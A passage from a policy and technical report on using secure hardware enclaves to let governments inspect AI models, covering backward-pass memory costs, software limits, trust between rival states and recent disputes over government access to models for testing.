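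These figures come from the blog of Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services, and independent measurements are scarce. In a separate post, Tinfoil (2026) says that before running its own tests, it found no public benchmarks for NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips and only one paper on enclaves that span several of the older Hopper chips.

None of the timings in the table includes a backward pass, which would need more memory. When a model only answers questions, its server can discard most of each layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them. A backward pass works from the last layer to the first and uses those results again, so the software has to keep them. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a width of 10,000, and the software keeps 20 vectors of that width for each token at each layer, with 16 bits per number. The stored results take up 4 GB for a prompt of 100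 tokens and 4 TB for a document of 100,000 tokens.

Memory is therefore not a problem for the short prompts in a GCG search, but it could be for attribution over a long document. The software can keep only one vector per token at each layer and recalculate the rest during the backward pass. This reduces the 4 TB to 200 GB but adds roughly one forward pass of computation. Parameter gradients require storing one more number per weight, unless the program uses each part of the gradient and then discards it.

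Backward passes also need different software. Programs that serve answers quickly are built for forward passes, and they often store weights in 8 bits or fewer. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the developer might have to load a more precise copy of the model into training software. The inspector would then need to check that this copy behaves like the one users are served. *vLLM-Lens* describes its tool as working only with the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) and suggests programs such as NNsight for other analysis.

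But training in an enclave is already possible. Tinfoil mentions measuring the overhead of further training for Kimi K2-Thinking, a large open model, and training requires backward passes.

### Would rival states accept an enclave?

As Trask and colleagues explain, an enclave's guarantees depend on trusting that the cloud company and chip manufacturer have too little to gain from colluding against the user. That trust may be reasonable in business, but it is much less reasonable between rival states, because a government may be able to force companies under its control to cooperate.

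The pilot ran on chips from Intel and NVIDIA, both American companies. If China inspected an American model on such chips, the chipmakers and the developer would be subject to American law. If the United States inspected a Chinese model on them, the Chinese developer would have to trust American hardware with its weights. The lowest layers of the enclave's software are also closed source, so neither side could examine them fully.

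Allied governments have doubts about the technology too. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, although it still makes attacks harder. This supports using an enclave as only one of several barriers between a rival and a secret model. Cankaya's system of network taps, which has not been built, would not need a chip that both sides trust.

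There is no public report of a state receiving gradient access to another country's closed model. The closest case is Singapore's part in the Gemini pilot, in which a government institute tested a foreign company's closed model but saw only the model's responses.

Government access to models is fragile even between close allies. In September 2026, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the two companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute while it took steps to make sure American systems were secure. By October 11 the administration had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A rival state seeking gradients would need a formal agreement that sets out when either government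 may stop an inspection, and what happens to the results if it does.
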